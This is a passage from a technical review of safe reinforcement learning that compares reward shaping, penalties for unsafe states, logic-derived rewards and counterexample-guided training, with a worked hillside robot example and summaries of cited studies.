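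A potential of −5 at c is therefore a first guess at the robot's expected return from there, which experience gradually corrects. The condition on terminal states is needed because the robot never acts at U, so experience can't correct a wrong value there.

The guess helps at first. Without shaping, a fall on the first attempt leaves the estimate for "short" at 0. With −5 at c and a learning rate of 0.5, the same fall lowers it to −2, and the robot switches to the long path.

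However, the effect wears off. The robot still sometimes tries "short" through random exploration, and every successful crossing moves the estimate halfway towards 1. Starting from −2, four successes in a row take it to −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.81. The last estimate is above 0.64, the value of the long path, so the robot goes back to the short path. If ε is 0.1, the robot explores "short" about once in 20 episodes, so four attempts take about 80 episodes. Further slips delay the return, but by less each time, because the robot also learns about the refund from each fall.

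Advice about the goal works faster still. Suppose the designer gives s1 a potential of 0.8, s2 a potential of 1, and every other state 0. The first step onto the long path then brings an extra reward of 0.64. The estimate for "long" rises to 0.32 after one trip and 0.56 after three, compared with 0.08 after three trips without shaping. These potentials are about as good as advice can be, because they equal the best returns available from s1 and s2. But the estimate for "short" still settles around 0.8, and the robot ends up taking the short path.

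### Building a potential from a winning region

Jiang and colleagues worked out how to turn a winning region into a potential. They studied continuing tasks, such as cleaning a building, which have no episodes or terminal states. Discounting can lead an agent to give up long-term reward for quick gains in these tasks, so they judged a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Earlier proofs about shaping covered only discounted reward.

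Their potential depends on the action as well as the state:

Φ(s, a) = C if the winning region contains (s, a)

Φ(s, a) = d(s, a) otherwise, where d(s, a) is always less than C

C can be any constant, and d can be any function that stays below C. For the robot that should keep a human in view, C was 1 and d was the negative of the robot's distance from the winning region. The designer writes only the temporal-logic formula and does not need to know how large the task's own rewards are.

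The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. The formula has no γ because the task has no discount. If the agent follows the best policy for n steps, the extra rewards telescope to the last potential minus the first. The average reward divides this difference by n, so its effect vanishes as n grows, and the best policy has the same average reward with or without shaping.

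The theorem states that the agent can learn the values Q̂(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q\* gives the true values in the original task. Here the shift can differ between two actions in the same state, so the agent must not simply choose the action with the highest Q̂. It recovers the best policy by adding the potential back:

π*(s) = the action a with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

Suppose the recommended action has a true value of 5 and a potential of 1, and another action has a true value of 4.5 and a potential of 0. The learned values are the true values minus the potentials, or 4 and 4.5. An agent that compared only these would favour the wrong action, because the advice has lowered the recommended action's learned value. Adding the potentials back gives 5 and 4.5 again.

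During learning, the agent does not yet know a*, so it chooses an action using its current estimate of Q̂ + Φ. If the values are stored in a table, the method then amounts to ordinary learning with Φ(s, a) as the initial estimate of each action's value.

Jiang and colleagues restricted the method to invariants, which are requirements on each state separately, such as "always in the kitchen". They excluded requirements that depend on history, such as the checkpoint rule, because the potential would then also depend on the automaton's state. According to Bahrpeyma, the original guarantee for discounted tasks also covers such potentials, as long as the agent's state includes the automaton's state.

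### Tests with good and bad advice

Jiang and colleagues compared three R-learning agents. R-learning resembles Q-learning but subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward instead of discounting future rewards. One agent had no advice, one received the shaping reward, and one had a shield that blocked every action the advice ruled out.

In the sweeping task, a robot moved up to three cells at a time around a grid of rooms and earned reward for finding dirt. One piece of advice was to stay in the kitchen. The other was to keep the human in view, because dirt often appeared where the human was. In the cart-pole task, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within 2.4 units of the centre of a track. The agent had no full model of the cart's motion, so the researchers approximated the winning region by predicting the cart's next position from its speed. In the third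 task, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid received a reward of 100 for reaching a target cell and then reappeared in a random cell. The advice was to move only down or right.

| Advice | Result with accurate advice | What made the advice inaccurate | Result with inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | Shield good from the start, shaping soon level, both much faster than no advice | Dirt also appeared in the corridor | Shield missed the corridor; shaping learned to sweep it |
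| Keep the human in view | Shield best; the other two never reached the best average | Dirt also appeared in the corridor | Shield kept following the human; shaping learned to do better |
| Keep the cart in range | Shield and shaping both far ahead; no advice failed in most runs | The stated range was 2 instead of 2.4 | Shield earned less than shaping |
| Move down or right | Shield best | A wall blocked that route from some cells | Shield fell short of the best average; shaping still beat no advice |

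On the grid, the researchers also tried a hand-written potential, the negative of the distance to the target, and it did about as well as the one they generated from the formula.

With accurate advice, the shield did at least as well as shaping in every task. The argument for shaping therefore depends on the chance that the advice is wrong, and the experiments support that argument well. In all four cases, the shaped agent could discover that the advice was reducing its reward, but the shielded agent could not.

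But in every error, the advice ruled out something harmless and rewarding, such as leaving the kitchen. Jiang and colleagues describe the actions it rules out as "not inherently unsafe", merely not recommended. None of the tests covered the hillside situation, where the advice is right about a danger but the reward favours taking the risk.

The hillside becomes a continuing task if the robot returns to s0 as soon as it reaches G or U. The long path then earns 1 every three steps, or 0.33 per step. The short path earns 0.8 per attempt and takes 1.2 steps on average, or 0.67 per step. The advice "always not unsafe" is completely accurate here and would steer the robot towards the long path at first. But the theorem that allows the cleaning robot to leave the kitchen also applies here, so the best policy is still to take the short path, even though the robot will keep falling.

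The test with the human also shows that shaping does not prevent all mistakes during training. The shaped agent still chose some actions at random, and these made it lose sight of the human even though the advice was correct. In that task, the result was missed dirt. If losing sight of the human had counted as an accident, the agent would have kept having accidents for as long as it explored.

### How much advice helps, and how much bad advice hurts

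The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) offers one explanation of why shaping can speed up learning. The thesis measures learning by regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. Existing upper bounds on regret grow with the diameter of the MDP, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so shaping cannot change it. Dai replaces it with a measure that adds up how far each reward along the way falls short of the maximum. Shaping changes those rewards and therefore the bound on regret.

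In a large class of MDPs, the change is surprisingly small, since no potential can raise or lower this cost by more than a factor of two. The result concerns a worst-case limit for algorithms such as UCRL2, which explore systematically by assuming the best about actions they have rarely tried. An agent that explores at random may gain much more from shaping, because it is slow to find distant goals without help. The result suggests that some of the benefit of shaping comes from making up for poor exploration.

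Müller and Kudenko (2026) provide the most direct test of bad advice in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They used an AI model that handles both images and text instead of formal analysis. They showed the model pairs of images, asked it which was closer to the goal, and trained a potential on its answers. The agents controlled simulated robot arms and received a reward of 1 per step once the object was in place.

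In a door-opening experiment, they replaced the AI model with correct answers calculated from the simulator, then reversed a chosen share of them. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Advice that was right at least 60 per cent of the time made learning faster. When the advice was wrong more often than right, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than agents with no advice. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agents learned to open the door.

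This is what the theorem predicts. But Müller and Kudenko report that even the agents given wrong advice eventually did better than those given none, possibly because the extra reward made them explore more. Some of the benefit of good advice may therefore not depend on its content.

They also tested an existing method that adds the AI model's learned judgements directly to the reward, without the potential formula. This interfered with learning a good policy in three of the five tasks in their main comparison, while shaping with potentials improved on the original reward in all five.

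A smaller study, Kormann's (2022) bachelor's thesis *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping for Planning Domains in Jani*, used formal models with both goal states and unsafe "avoid" states. Kormann trained deep Q-learning agents with a reward of 100 at goals and −100 at avoid states, and added hand-written potentials that measured progress towards the goal. Shaping clearly helped only in a block-stacking task with eight or ten blocks, where agents without it rarely or never succeeded. The improvement did not extend to a separate set of starting positions. In a sliding-tile puzzle, hardly any agent reached the goal with or without shaping. The agents reached avoid states about equally often with and without shaping, unsurprisingly, because the potentials contained no information about danger.

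The thesis also shows how a hand-written potential can mislead the agent. One version gave 10 points for every block in its final position, whatever was underneath. A tower built on the wrong block scored well, although the agent would have to take it apart before finishing. A better version counted a block only if all the blocks below it were also correct. A distance computed from the model would avoid this mistake, because it would count the moves needed to take the tower apart.

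### How the guarantee fails in practice

Potentials can preserve the best policy and still make it hard to find. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount factor is 0.8. At a distance of 20, a step towards the goal earns 0.8 × (−19) + 20 = 4.8, and a step away from it earns 0.8 × (−21) + 20 = 3.2. Both rewards are positive, so an agent that happens to step away first has no immediate reason to try anything else. The rewards balance out over the whole task, but the agent has to explore enough to learn this.

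Large potentials near the goal cause a different problem. If s2 had a potential of 5, the robot would receive 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 on arriving at G. Müller and Kudenko kept every potential below 0.9 when the goal reward was 1, so that reaching the goal always brought a positive reward. Bahrpeyma also cites an earlier finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential affects how well deep networks learn, although in theory this should make no difference.

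Other failures break the guarantee itself. A designer may want strong advice early in training and weaker advice later, and the obvious method is to multiply the extra reward by a weight that falls over time. Suppose c has potential −5 and the weight drops from 1 to 0.9 while the robot is there. The robot pays 4 on entering c and gets back only 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, so the advice has become a small penalty. According to Bahrpeyma, the designer has to put the weight w inside the formula:

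F = γ w(next step) Φ(s′) − w(this step) Φ(s)

The robot then loses 3.6 and gets 3.6 back. This follows from a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which allows the potential to change during training as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

Deep Q-learning makes this harder because the agent stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a step, the stored reward is out of date. Updating only one of the two potentials in that reward destroys the cancellation. Updating both gives a valid shaping reward for that moment, but the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem after every change. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential during learning and recalculate the stored rewards, citing the 2012 theorem in support. Bahrpeyma finds that their description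 doesn't show the theorem applies. A potential that a model checker computes once before training avoids this problem, unless the designer later corrects the model.

Published proofs can also be wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that it could change the best policy, and that correcting the error removed much of the benefit. Their replacement applies the advice directly to the agent's choice of actions, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero.

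When a neural network supplies the potential, the programmer has to set it to zero explicitly at terminal states, as Müller and Kudenko do, because nothing in the network's training makes its output zero there. Bahrpeyma recommends checking shaped agents for cycles that let them collect extra reward and for unintended reward at terminal states, testing them with deliberately wrong advice, and evaluating them by the original reward throughout.

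## Second view: penalise danger in the reward

The second view is that a reward function is wrong if its best policy falls one time in five. Advice that doesn't change which policy is best can't fix this, so the designer should correct the reward until the best policy avoids danger. Formal analysis can show which states to penalise and how large the penalty must be. Some methods derive the whole reward from a temporal-logic formula.

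*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a test for mistakes of this kind. The designer compares a guaranteed outcome, such as not deploying a car, with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash, and finds the crash probability that makes the two equally good under the reward function. The designer can then convert this probability into kilometres per collision and compare it with the risk that people actually accept.

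On the hillside, the long path is the certain outcome, and this reward makes the two paths equally good when the robot falls on 36 per cent of its crossings by the short path. Anyone who trains the robot with this reward therefore accepts 36 falls in a hundred crossings to save two steps, which few designers would do.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the robot receives −P on entering U. The return of "short" is then

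0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × P = 0.8 − 0.16P

because the penalty arrives one step after the slip. The long path still returns 0.64, so it becomes the better choice when P is above 1. If the designer puts the penalty on entering c instead, it arrives a step earlier and the return is 0.8 − 0.2P. A penalty above 0.8 is then enough. Unlike a negative potential at c, this penalty brings no refund when the robot leaves.

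Penalising the robot at c also takes effect sooner in training. When only U carried a penalty and the robot could brake or steer at c, it had to slide onto the slope three times before the penalty began to lower the estimate for "short". With the penalty at c, the first slide lowers the estimate, although that slide still ends in a fall.

The difference is small for one step but large for many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a general threshold for the penalty in deterministic environments. It assumes that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that an agent in a safe state can stay safe forever, and that an unsafe action leads to an accident within H steps whatever the agent does next. After the accident, the agent receives −C at every later step.

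At best, an unsafe action brings H steps of the highest reward and then the penalty:

r_max (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H/(1 − γ)

At worst, a safe policy brings the lowest reward for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the best unsafe return is below the worst safe return. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The threshold grows exponentially with H, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty at every step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it takes these values:

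| Steps until the penalty starts (H) | Penalty per step (C) | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

If a one-way road ends at a cliff after 50 steps and only the cliff carries a penalty, the penalty C must be about 193. A model checker can identify the whole road as losing, and if the penalty starts at the entrance, C = 0.11 is enough. Finding losing states is the main contribution of formal analysis to the second view, because a designer without a model usually knows where the cliff is but not which roads lead only there.

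Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give the same advice in *Safe Value Functions*. If one doomed state leads to another, they recommend that designers "penalize the one that occurs first". They prove that in a deterministic system with a limit on the time to failure, some finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and that a larger penalty does not harm the task.

Their satellite example shows that the required penalty also depends on the task's reward. The satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the reward is 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If the reward is 1 anywhere near the target height, whatever the speed, the satellite can collect it even when it is already certain to fail, and the penalty has to be 111. If the reward instead subtracts points for high speed and thrust, the penalty has to be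 at least 136, because the satellite could otherwise lose fewer points by failing early.

Other papers give similar thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (2023) derives one for costs instead of rewards, with the same exponential growth. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023), every step has a small cost, and the penalty must exceed the length of the longest of all the shortest paths, so that even a long detour has a lower total cost than one violation. According to the paper, a smaller penalty often works in practice.

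A designer can also remove the cause of the growth. *RECREG* (2026) uses "eventual discounting", which applies the discount only at unsafe states, so a delay before the accident no longer shrinks the penalty. It proves that minimising the expected penalty then gives the safest possible policy. This result applies to a policy trained only to avoid danger, with no task reward.

### What chance does to the threshold

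The satellite with the simple goal reward needs almost no penalty because a satellite that is certain to fail can never reach the goal. The hillside has the same kind of reward, but the robot can risk slipping and still reach the goal. With a penalty P at U, the best policy takes the short path whenever the probability of slipping is below 0.36/(1 + 0.8P).

| Penalty at U | Slip probability below which the robot takes the short path |
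|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 0.045% |

With any fixed penalty, the robot will therefore take the short path if the risk of falling is small enough. If it slipped once in a million crossings, the designer would need a penalty of about 450,000 to keep it on the long path. No single penalty can rule out "short" at every slip probability above zero, as the winning region does.

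In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a threshold for stochastic environments that has this problem. They call an action unacceptable if its risk is at least p, and assume that every such action causes an accident within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula divides by qγ^H − p. They also note that q cannot exceed p. The divisor is therefore negative, and no penalty satisfies their condition for rewards between 0 and 1. A penalty can separate unacceptable actions from acceptable ones only if the unacceptable ones are clearly riskier.

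A very large penalty does not always work either. Suppose loose rocks create a 5 per cent chance of a fall on the last step of the long path, and the robot can also wait at s0 for ever with a return of 0. The robot takes the short path if the penalty is below 1.5, takes the long path if it is between 1.5 and 19, and waits at s0 if it is above 19. Massiani and colleagues expect this kind of harm wherever no policy is certain to avoid failure.

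Penalties also cannot express a limit on risk. Suppose that, in the original hillside example, the designer accepts a fall in at most 5 per cent of crossings. The best policy within that limit takes the short path a quarter of the time. But the robot always takes the short path if the penalty at U is below 1, and never takes it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 1, both paths return 0.64, so every mixture of the two is equally good, even always taking the short path. Massiani and colleagues find the same result in a smaller example and conclude that penalties alone do not suit tasks that permit some risk.

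Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, aim for the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, whether or not it is zero. They study tasks without a discount and propose a penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest expected time before an episode ends. Each change of policy is measured by the difference it makes to the probability of ending safely, at the starting state where that difference is greatest. The controllability is the smallest of these differences. If actions barely affect the risk, the controllability is close to zero and the penalty has to be very large.

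For the hillside, the diameter is 3 and the controllability is 0.2, so the formula gives a penalty of 15. The hillside is a counterexample to their theorem that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. Without a discount, the robot already prefers the long path, so it needs no penalty. The formula makes more sense as a way to find a penalty large enough for any task with rewards in the given range.

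Calculating the penalty exactly requires a model. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore also let the agent estimate it during training, as the difference between the lowest and highest values learned so far. The estimate starts at zero and grows, so the agent has to enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid them.

### Paying the agent to satisfy a formula

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) presents a method, logically constrained reinforcement learning, that avoids choosing a penalty. The designer writes the whole task as an LTL formula, and the agent learns on the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. The agent receives a positive reward when the automaton enters certain accepting states, and zero otherwise.

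For the hillside, the formula is "always not unsafe, and eventually goal". Suppose the robot stays at G after arriving and receives a reward of 1 on arrival and at every later step. A fall brings no penalty, but it permanently violates the formula, so the robot loses all the reward it could have collected at G.

With the usual discount of 0.8, this reward alone does not help. The rewards at G are worth 5 in total. The short path satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, so it returns 0.8 × 5 = 4. The long path always satisfies it, but the robot arrives two steps later, so it returns 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only when the agent receives a reward. Delay then no longer lowers the return, so the long path returns 5 and the short path still returns 4. Dividing these returns by 5 gives 1 and 0.8, exactly the probabilities of satisfying the formula.

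Their main theorem is that when the discount factor is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. How close it must be depends on the environment. With an ordinary discount, the hillside needs a factor above 0.89, but if the robot slipped only once in 100 crossings, the factor would have to be above 0.995.

If delay does not reduce the return, a robot that could wait at s0 might never set off, because waiting first would also return 5. Hasanbeig and colleagues define the policy to choose at random among tied actions, so the robot would eventually leave.

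Tasks with several recurring goals need an extra rule. If a robot has to keep visiting two rooms, rewarding it for each visit would let it stay in one and collect reward forever. The method therefore keeps a list of the goals the robot has not yet visited in the current round, and rewards it only for reaching those. When the robot has visited them all, the list resets to include every goal.

The agent needs correct labels for the states it visits, but it doesn't need a model of how its actions change the state, because it can update the automaton by reading the labels. In finite environments, the guarantee also relies on the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, including that the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. Hasanbeig and colleagues say that, for neural networks, guarantees of convergence to a truly optimal policy "are not well developed".

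The guarantee covers only the final policy. Hasanbeig's thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), treats safety during learning as a separate problem.

### Checking a reward function before training

Designers who write the reward by hand can check it with formal methods before any agent uses it. *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) represents a reward function as a set of automata, one for each aim. For a simulated racing car, the aims included staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h on straights and avoiding damage. Each automaton gives a reward that depends on its current state, and the agent receives a single number that combines these rewards.

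The designer then states requirements that the reward must meet, and the model checker UPPAAL tests them for every combination of inputs, with the inputs rounded to a fixed set of values. If a requirement fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample and the designer corrects the reward. Finally, a program translates the automata into a monitor that runs alongside the agent and gives it rewards. The racing reward had six automata with 21 states in total, and the checks helped Mallozzi and colleagues find and fix several mistakes.

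One requirement was that the speed reward must be negative when the car is on a straight road and driving more than 10 km/h below the target speed. Another was that the total reward must be positive when the car is undamaged, in the centre of the road and within 10 km/h of the target speed. The printed formula for this second requirement also includes the condition that the car is more than 10 km/h too slow. If "speed error" means the distance from the target speed, no state meets both speed conditions, and the model checker would approve any reward function on this requirement. The formal requirements therefore need to be checked too, for instance by testing whether any state meets their conditions.

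Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with an existing one, averaging the results over 100 training runs that each lasted until the car had completed 20 laps.

| | Existing reward, no opponents | Checked reward, no opponents | Existing reward, opponents | Checked reward, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 303 | 146 | 1,313 | 926 |
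| Time in centre of road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The agent learned faster with the checked reward, but that reward also contained much more detail about the task, such as when to slow down for a curve, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checking.

This kind of check also covers only the reward function, not the behaviour it produces. On the hillside, a penalty of 0.5 at U would satisfy the requirement "falling always brings a negative reward", but the best policy would still take the short path.

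### From a proved model to a penalty

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch (2023) start from a hybrid-systems model of safe behaviour that engineers have already proved correct. Such a model combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. They adapted a model of train protection to a car that has to obey changing speed limits.

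In the model, a car below the speed limit may choose any acceleration from −B to A, and a car above it may not accelerate. If the distance to the next speed limit is S or less, the car must brake as hard as it can. The distance S is

S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

where v is the current speed, d is the next limit and ε is the longest time between decisions. The first term is the distance the car needs to brake from v to d. The second allows for the car accelerating until its next decision. The car in their tests could accelerate or brake at 3 m/s² and made a decision every 0.1 seconds. At 80 km/h, approaching a limit of 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 66 metres before the sign.

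The ModelPlex method turns the proved model into a runtime monitor, a formula that needs only simple arithmetic on the car's measurements before and after each decision. The monitor reports a violation when the car fails to brake in time, not just when it passes the sign too fast. A penalty based on this monitor therefore arrives before the accident, as does a penalty at c instead of U.

The monitor's answer is yes or no, so Qian and Mitsch convert it into a number that also shows how far the car is from the boundary:

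- The requirement "x is at least 0" has the value x.
- "And" takes the smallest value, because the worst failure decides.
- "Or" takes the largest value, because one satisfied option is enough.
- An exact equality would have the value 0 whenever it holds and would hide everything joined to it by "and", so the conversion ignores it when it holds and otherwise counts the size of the error.

They prove that a positive result means the monitor is satisfied and a negative result means a violation. Zero can mean either.

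Suppose the limit is 22 m/s and a car far from the next sign drives at 22.5 m/s while accelerating at 1 m/s². The option for cars below the limit has the value −0.5, because the car is 0.5 m/s too fast. The option for cars above the limit has the value −1, because the car should not be accelerating. The option for full braking has the value −4. The result is the largest of the three values, −0.5.

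The agent receives its ordinary reward while it satisfies the monitor. When it violates the monitor, the negative number is added as a penalty. A scaling function can first change the size of this number but not its sign.

### Results with speed limits

Qian and Mitsch tested the method on a simulated road with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. The original reward had hand-written penalties for driving slowly, using energy, driving jerkily and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty with one from the monitor. In some tests, the car had to meet each new limit by the start of its zone. In others, it only had to meet the limit by the end of the zone, an unusual rule they chose to see whether the monitor could change what the agent learned.

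| Source of the speeding penalty | When the car must meet the limit | Epochs until training levelled off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | – | 3,000 | Most reward by the original measure |
| Monitor | Start of zone | 1,250 | Some agents kept to the limits; others entered slower zones too fast |
| Monitor | End of zone | 1,750 | No violations |
| Monitor, speed rescaled | End of zone | 3,000 | Violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
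| Monitor, as potential-based shaping | End of zone | 2,250 | No violations |

The monitor influenced the agents' behaviour but did not make them reliably safe. The failures under the ordinary rule matter most because they happened where the limit dropped, the situation the proved model was built to handle. The proof applies only to a car that follows the model, and a penalty encourages the agent to follow it but does not force it to.

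The training times are harder to interpret because the agent with the hand-written penalty differed from the others in both its reward and its learning rate, which was ten times higher.

The size of the penalty may explain some of the violations. Qian and Mitsch subtracted an extra 1 so that any violation would outweigh the other parts of the reward. But their printed formula, min(0, monitor value) − 1, also gives −1 when the monitor is satisfied. If the program follows this formula, every policy loses the same amount from the extra 1, because episodes did not end early after a violation. The penalty for an unsafe step then exceeds the penalty for a safe one only by the size of the monitor value, which can be very small.

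### Over-caution, tuning and units

One objection to penalties based on distance from danger is that they make agents too cautious. If a car earned more reward the further it stayed below the limit, it would drive very slowly. Qian and Mitsch reply that their penalty does not depend on the monitor's number while the car is safe. They also suggest a scaling function that gives more reward for driving close to the limit without crossing it. Even so, their safe agents left a larger gap below the limit than the agent with the hand-written penalty.

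Tuning the penalty is a more serious difficulty. Qian and Mitsch report brief violations in their experiments when the penalty was too low, and they recommend rescaling it. One of their rescaling functions cubes negative numbers, which turns −2 into −8 but also turns −0.5 into −0.125, so it penalises small violations less. Their function for speed avoids this by taking the cube root of violations smaller than 1. A person has to choose these functions, so the proved model determines which actions bring a penalty but not how large it should be.

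The right penalty size can be hard to find. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated Ant robot, which earned reward but massively violated the safety constraint with a penalty coefficient of 1, and never learned to earn reward with a coefficient of 5. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a simulated quadrotor needed a high penalty factor for stable learning, while a low one worked best in a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients can make the learning signal noisier and the agent overly conservative.

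Theory offers limited help with the agents that engineers train in practice. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Many algorithms, including the one Qian and Mitsch used, also reward the agent for acting somewhat randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that for such algorithms, a large penalty gives only approximate safety, though raising the penalty can make the approximation as close as the designer wants.

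*Position* (2025) argues that designers should set a limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty, and let the algorithm adjust the penalty's weight during training. With a fixed penalty, testing each new value requires a full training run. However, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods met the safety constraints and did better than constrained algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization. Thomas and colleagues avoid much of the tuning by calculating C from their formula and the rewards seen so far. When they set C by hand, larger values led to fewer accidents but slower learning.

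Mixing units is also a problem because the monitor compares speeds, accelerations and distances as plain numbers. The car that was 0.5 m/s over the limit received a penalty of 0.5. If the same model measured speed in km/h, the first option would have the value −1.8, the second would still be −1, and the penalty would double to 1 for the same driving. Qian and Mitsch therefore scale each quantity separately, so that speeding can count for more than having better brakes than the model assumes. But the agent with separately scaled speed was the one that entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. They suggest adding a shield for the violations that remain.

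## Third view: choose what the agent practises

A penalty changes the agent's behaviour only after the agent has received it. If the robot slipped on the short path once in a thousand crossings, it would need about a thousand crossings to reach the slope once, however large the penalty at U. It would then have no experience of what to do on the slope.

The third view is that designers should let the agent take any action and use formal results to decide where it trains. The agent then practises more in the states that matter most for safety. It does as much of its practice as possible in simulation, because a simulator can put the robot on the slope a hundred times in a row without damaging anything.

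Gros and colleagues give another argument against keeping the agent away from danger. A component that learns to recognise unsafe states may label some harmless ones as unsafe. If it also stops the agent from entering those states, the agent can never discover the mistake.

### From real failures to a counterexample

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023), the agent alternates between online learning in the real environment and offline practice in small simulations built from its own failures. It starts with no model. The designer sets λ, the highest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state.

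The program first builds a rough map from the states the agent has visited. It divides the state space into boxes, which are rectangles for a robot moving on a plane, and labels each box safe or unsafe. Every visited unsafe state must lie in an unsafe box, and some safe states may too, up to a set error rate. Unvisited areas count as safe until the agent finds otherwise. The program also counts how often each action led from one box to another and uses these frequencies as transition probabilities. It then merges neighbouring boxes with the same label and nearly the same probabilities, so the map is coarse in open ground and detailed near danger. In one test, this reduced 3,200 states to 30.

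The program uses a statistical test to decide when the agent should stop and practise. After every real episode, it updates a probability distribution over the violation rate. It interrupts online learning when the odds that the true rate exceeds λ pass a threshold. In the experiments the threshold was 1, so the rate had to be more likely than not to exceed λ, and the program needed at least 50 samples before it could stop the agent. If the program starts by treating all violation rates as equally likely and λ is 0.1, five falls in the first 50 crossings are enough to stop the robot.

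The program then searches the map for a counterexample, the smallest part of it in which the agent can reach an unsafe state with a probability above λ. If λ is 0.1 on the hillside, the counterexample is:

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | short | c | 0.2 |
| c | any | U | 1 |

This path has a probability of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is above the limit. The counterexample leaves out s1, s2 and G because they contribute nothing to the risk. If λ were 0.25, there would be no counterexample.

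The program finds the smallest part by solving a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a transition. Ji and Filieri weight the choices so that the solver tends to select actions with high Q-values, which the agent is most likely to take. The program finds a second counterexample by excluding some of the choices in the first and solving the problem again. If the robot could brake or steer at c and fell either way, one counterexample might contain braking and the next steering.

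Offline practice then takes place inside the counterexample. The simulation starts at the initial state, takes the action the counterexample prescribes and draws the next box at random. To get a concrete step between the two boxes, it replays one that the agent has actually made. If no recorded step fits, the program discards the run. When the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty and updates its estimates as usual. After practice, the agent returns to the real environment, where it may still choose any action, and the statistical test restarts.

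### When practice and reward disagree

Suppose the robot has already learned values of 0.8 for "short" and 0.64 for "long". Offline practice with a penalty of 1 at U and a learning rate of 0.5 changes these estimates as follows.

| Simulated falls | Estimate for "short" at s0 | Estimate at c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.875 |

A single simulated fall is enough to make the robot prefer the long path. Practice works this quickly because every run in a counterexample leads to an unsafe state. The simulation leaves out the four in five crossings that succeed, so the robot slips every time it practises crossing the hillside.

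On the real hillside, the robot still tries "short" occasionally through random exploration, and two successful crossings in a row raise the estimate from −0.3 to 0.35 and then to 0.675. That is above 0.64, so the robot returns to the short path, falls too often, and has to practise again.

Ji and Filieri prove that if some policy with the highest possible reward also meets the safety requirement, the agent eventually converges to such a policy. The original hillside doesn't satisfy this condition when λ is 0.1, because the only policy with the highest return always takes the short path. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that in such cases the estimates may oscillate and the agent will eventually converge to the unsafe policy, though it may have fewer failures on the way. The designer then has to relax the safety requirement or choose between safety and reward.

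Even with practice, the robot therefore still needs a suitable reward. With a penalty of 2 at U in the real task, the long path has the higher return, and offline practice can help the robot learn this with fewer real falls.

### Safety rates in four environments

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four environments, in all of which the agent moves up, down, left or right:

- DiscreteGrid: the agent has to visit two goals in a fixed order, and 15 per cent of its moves go in a random direction.
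- FrozenLake8x8: the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction.
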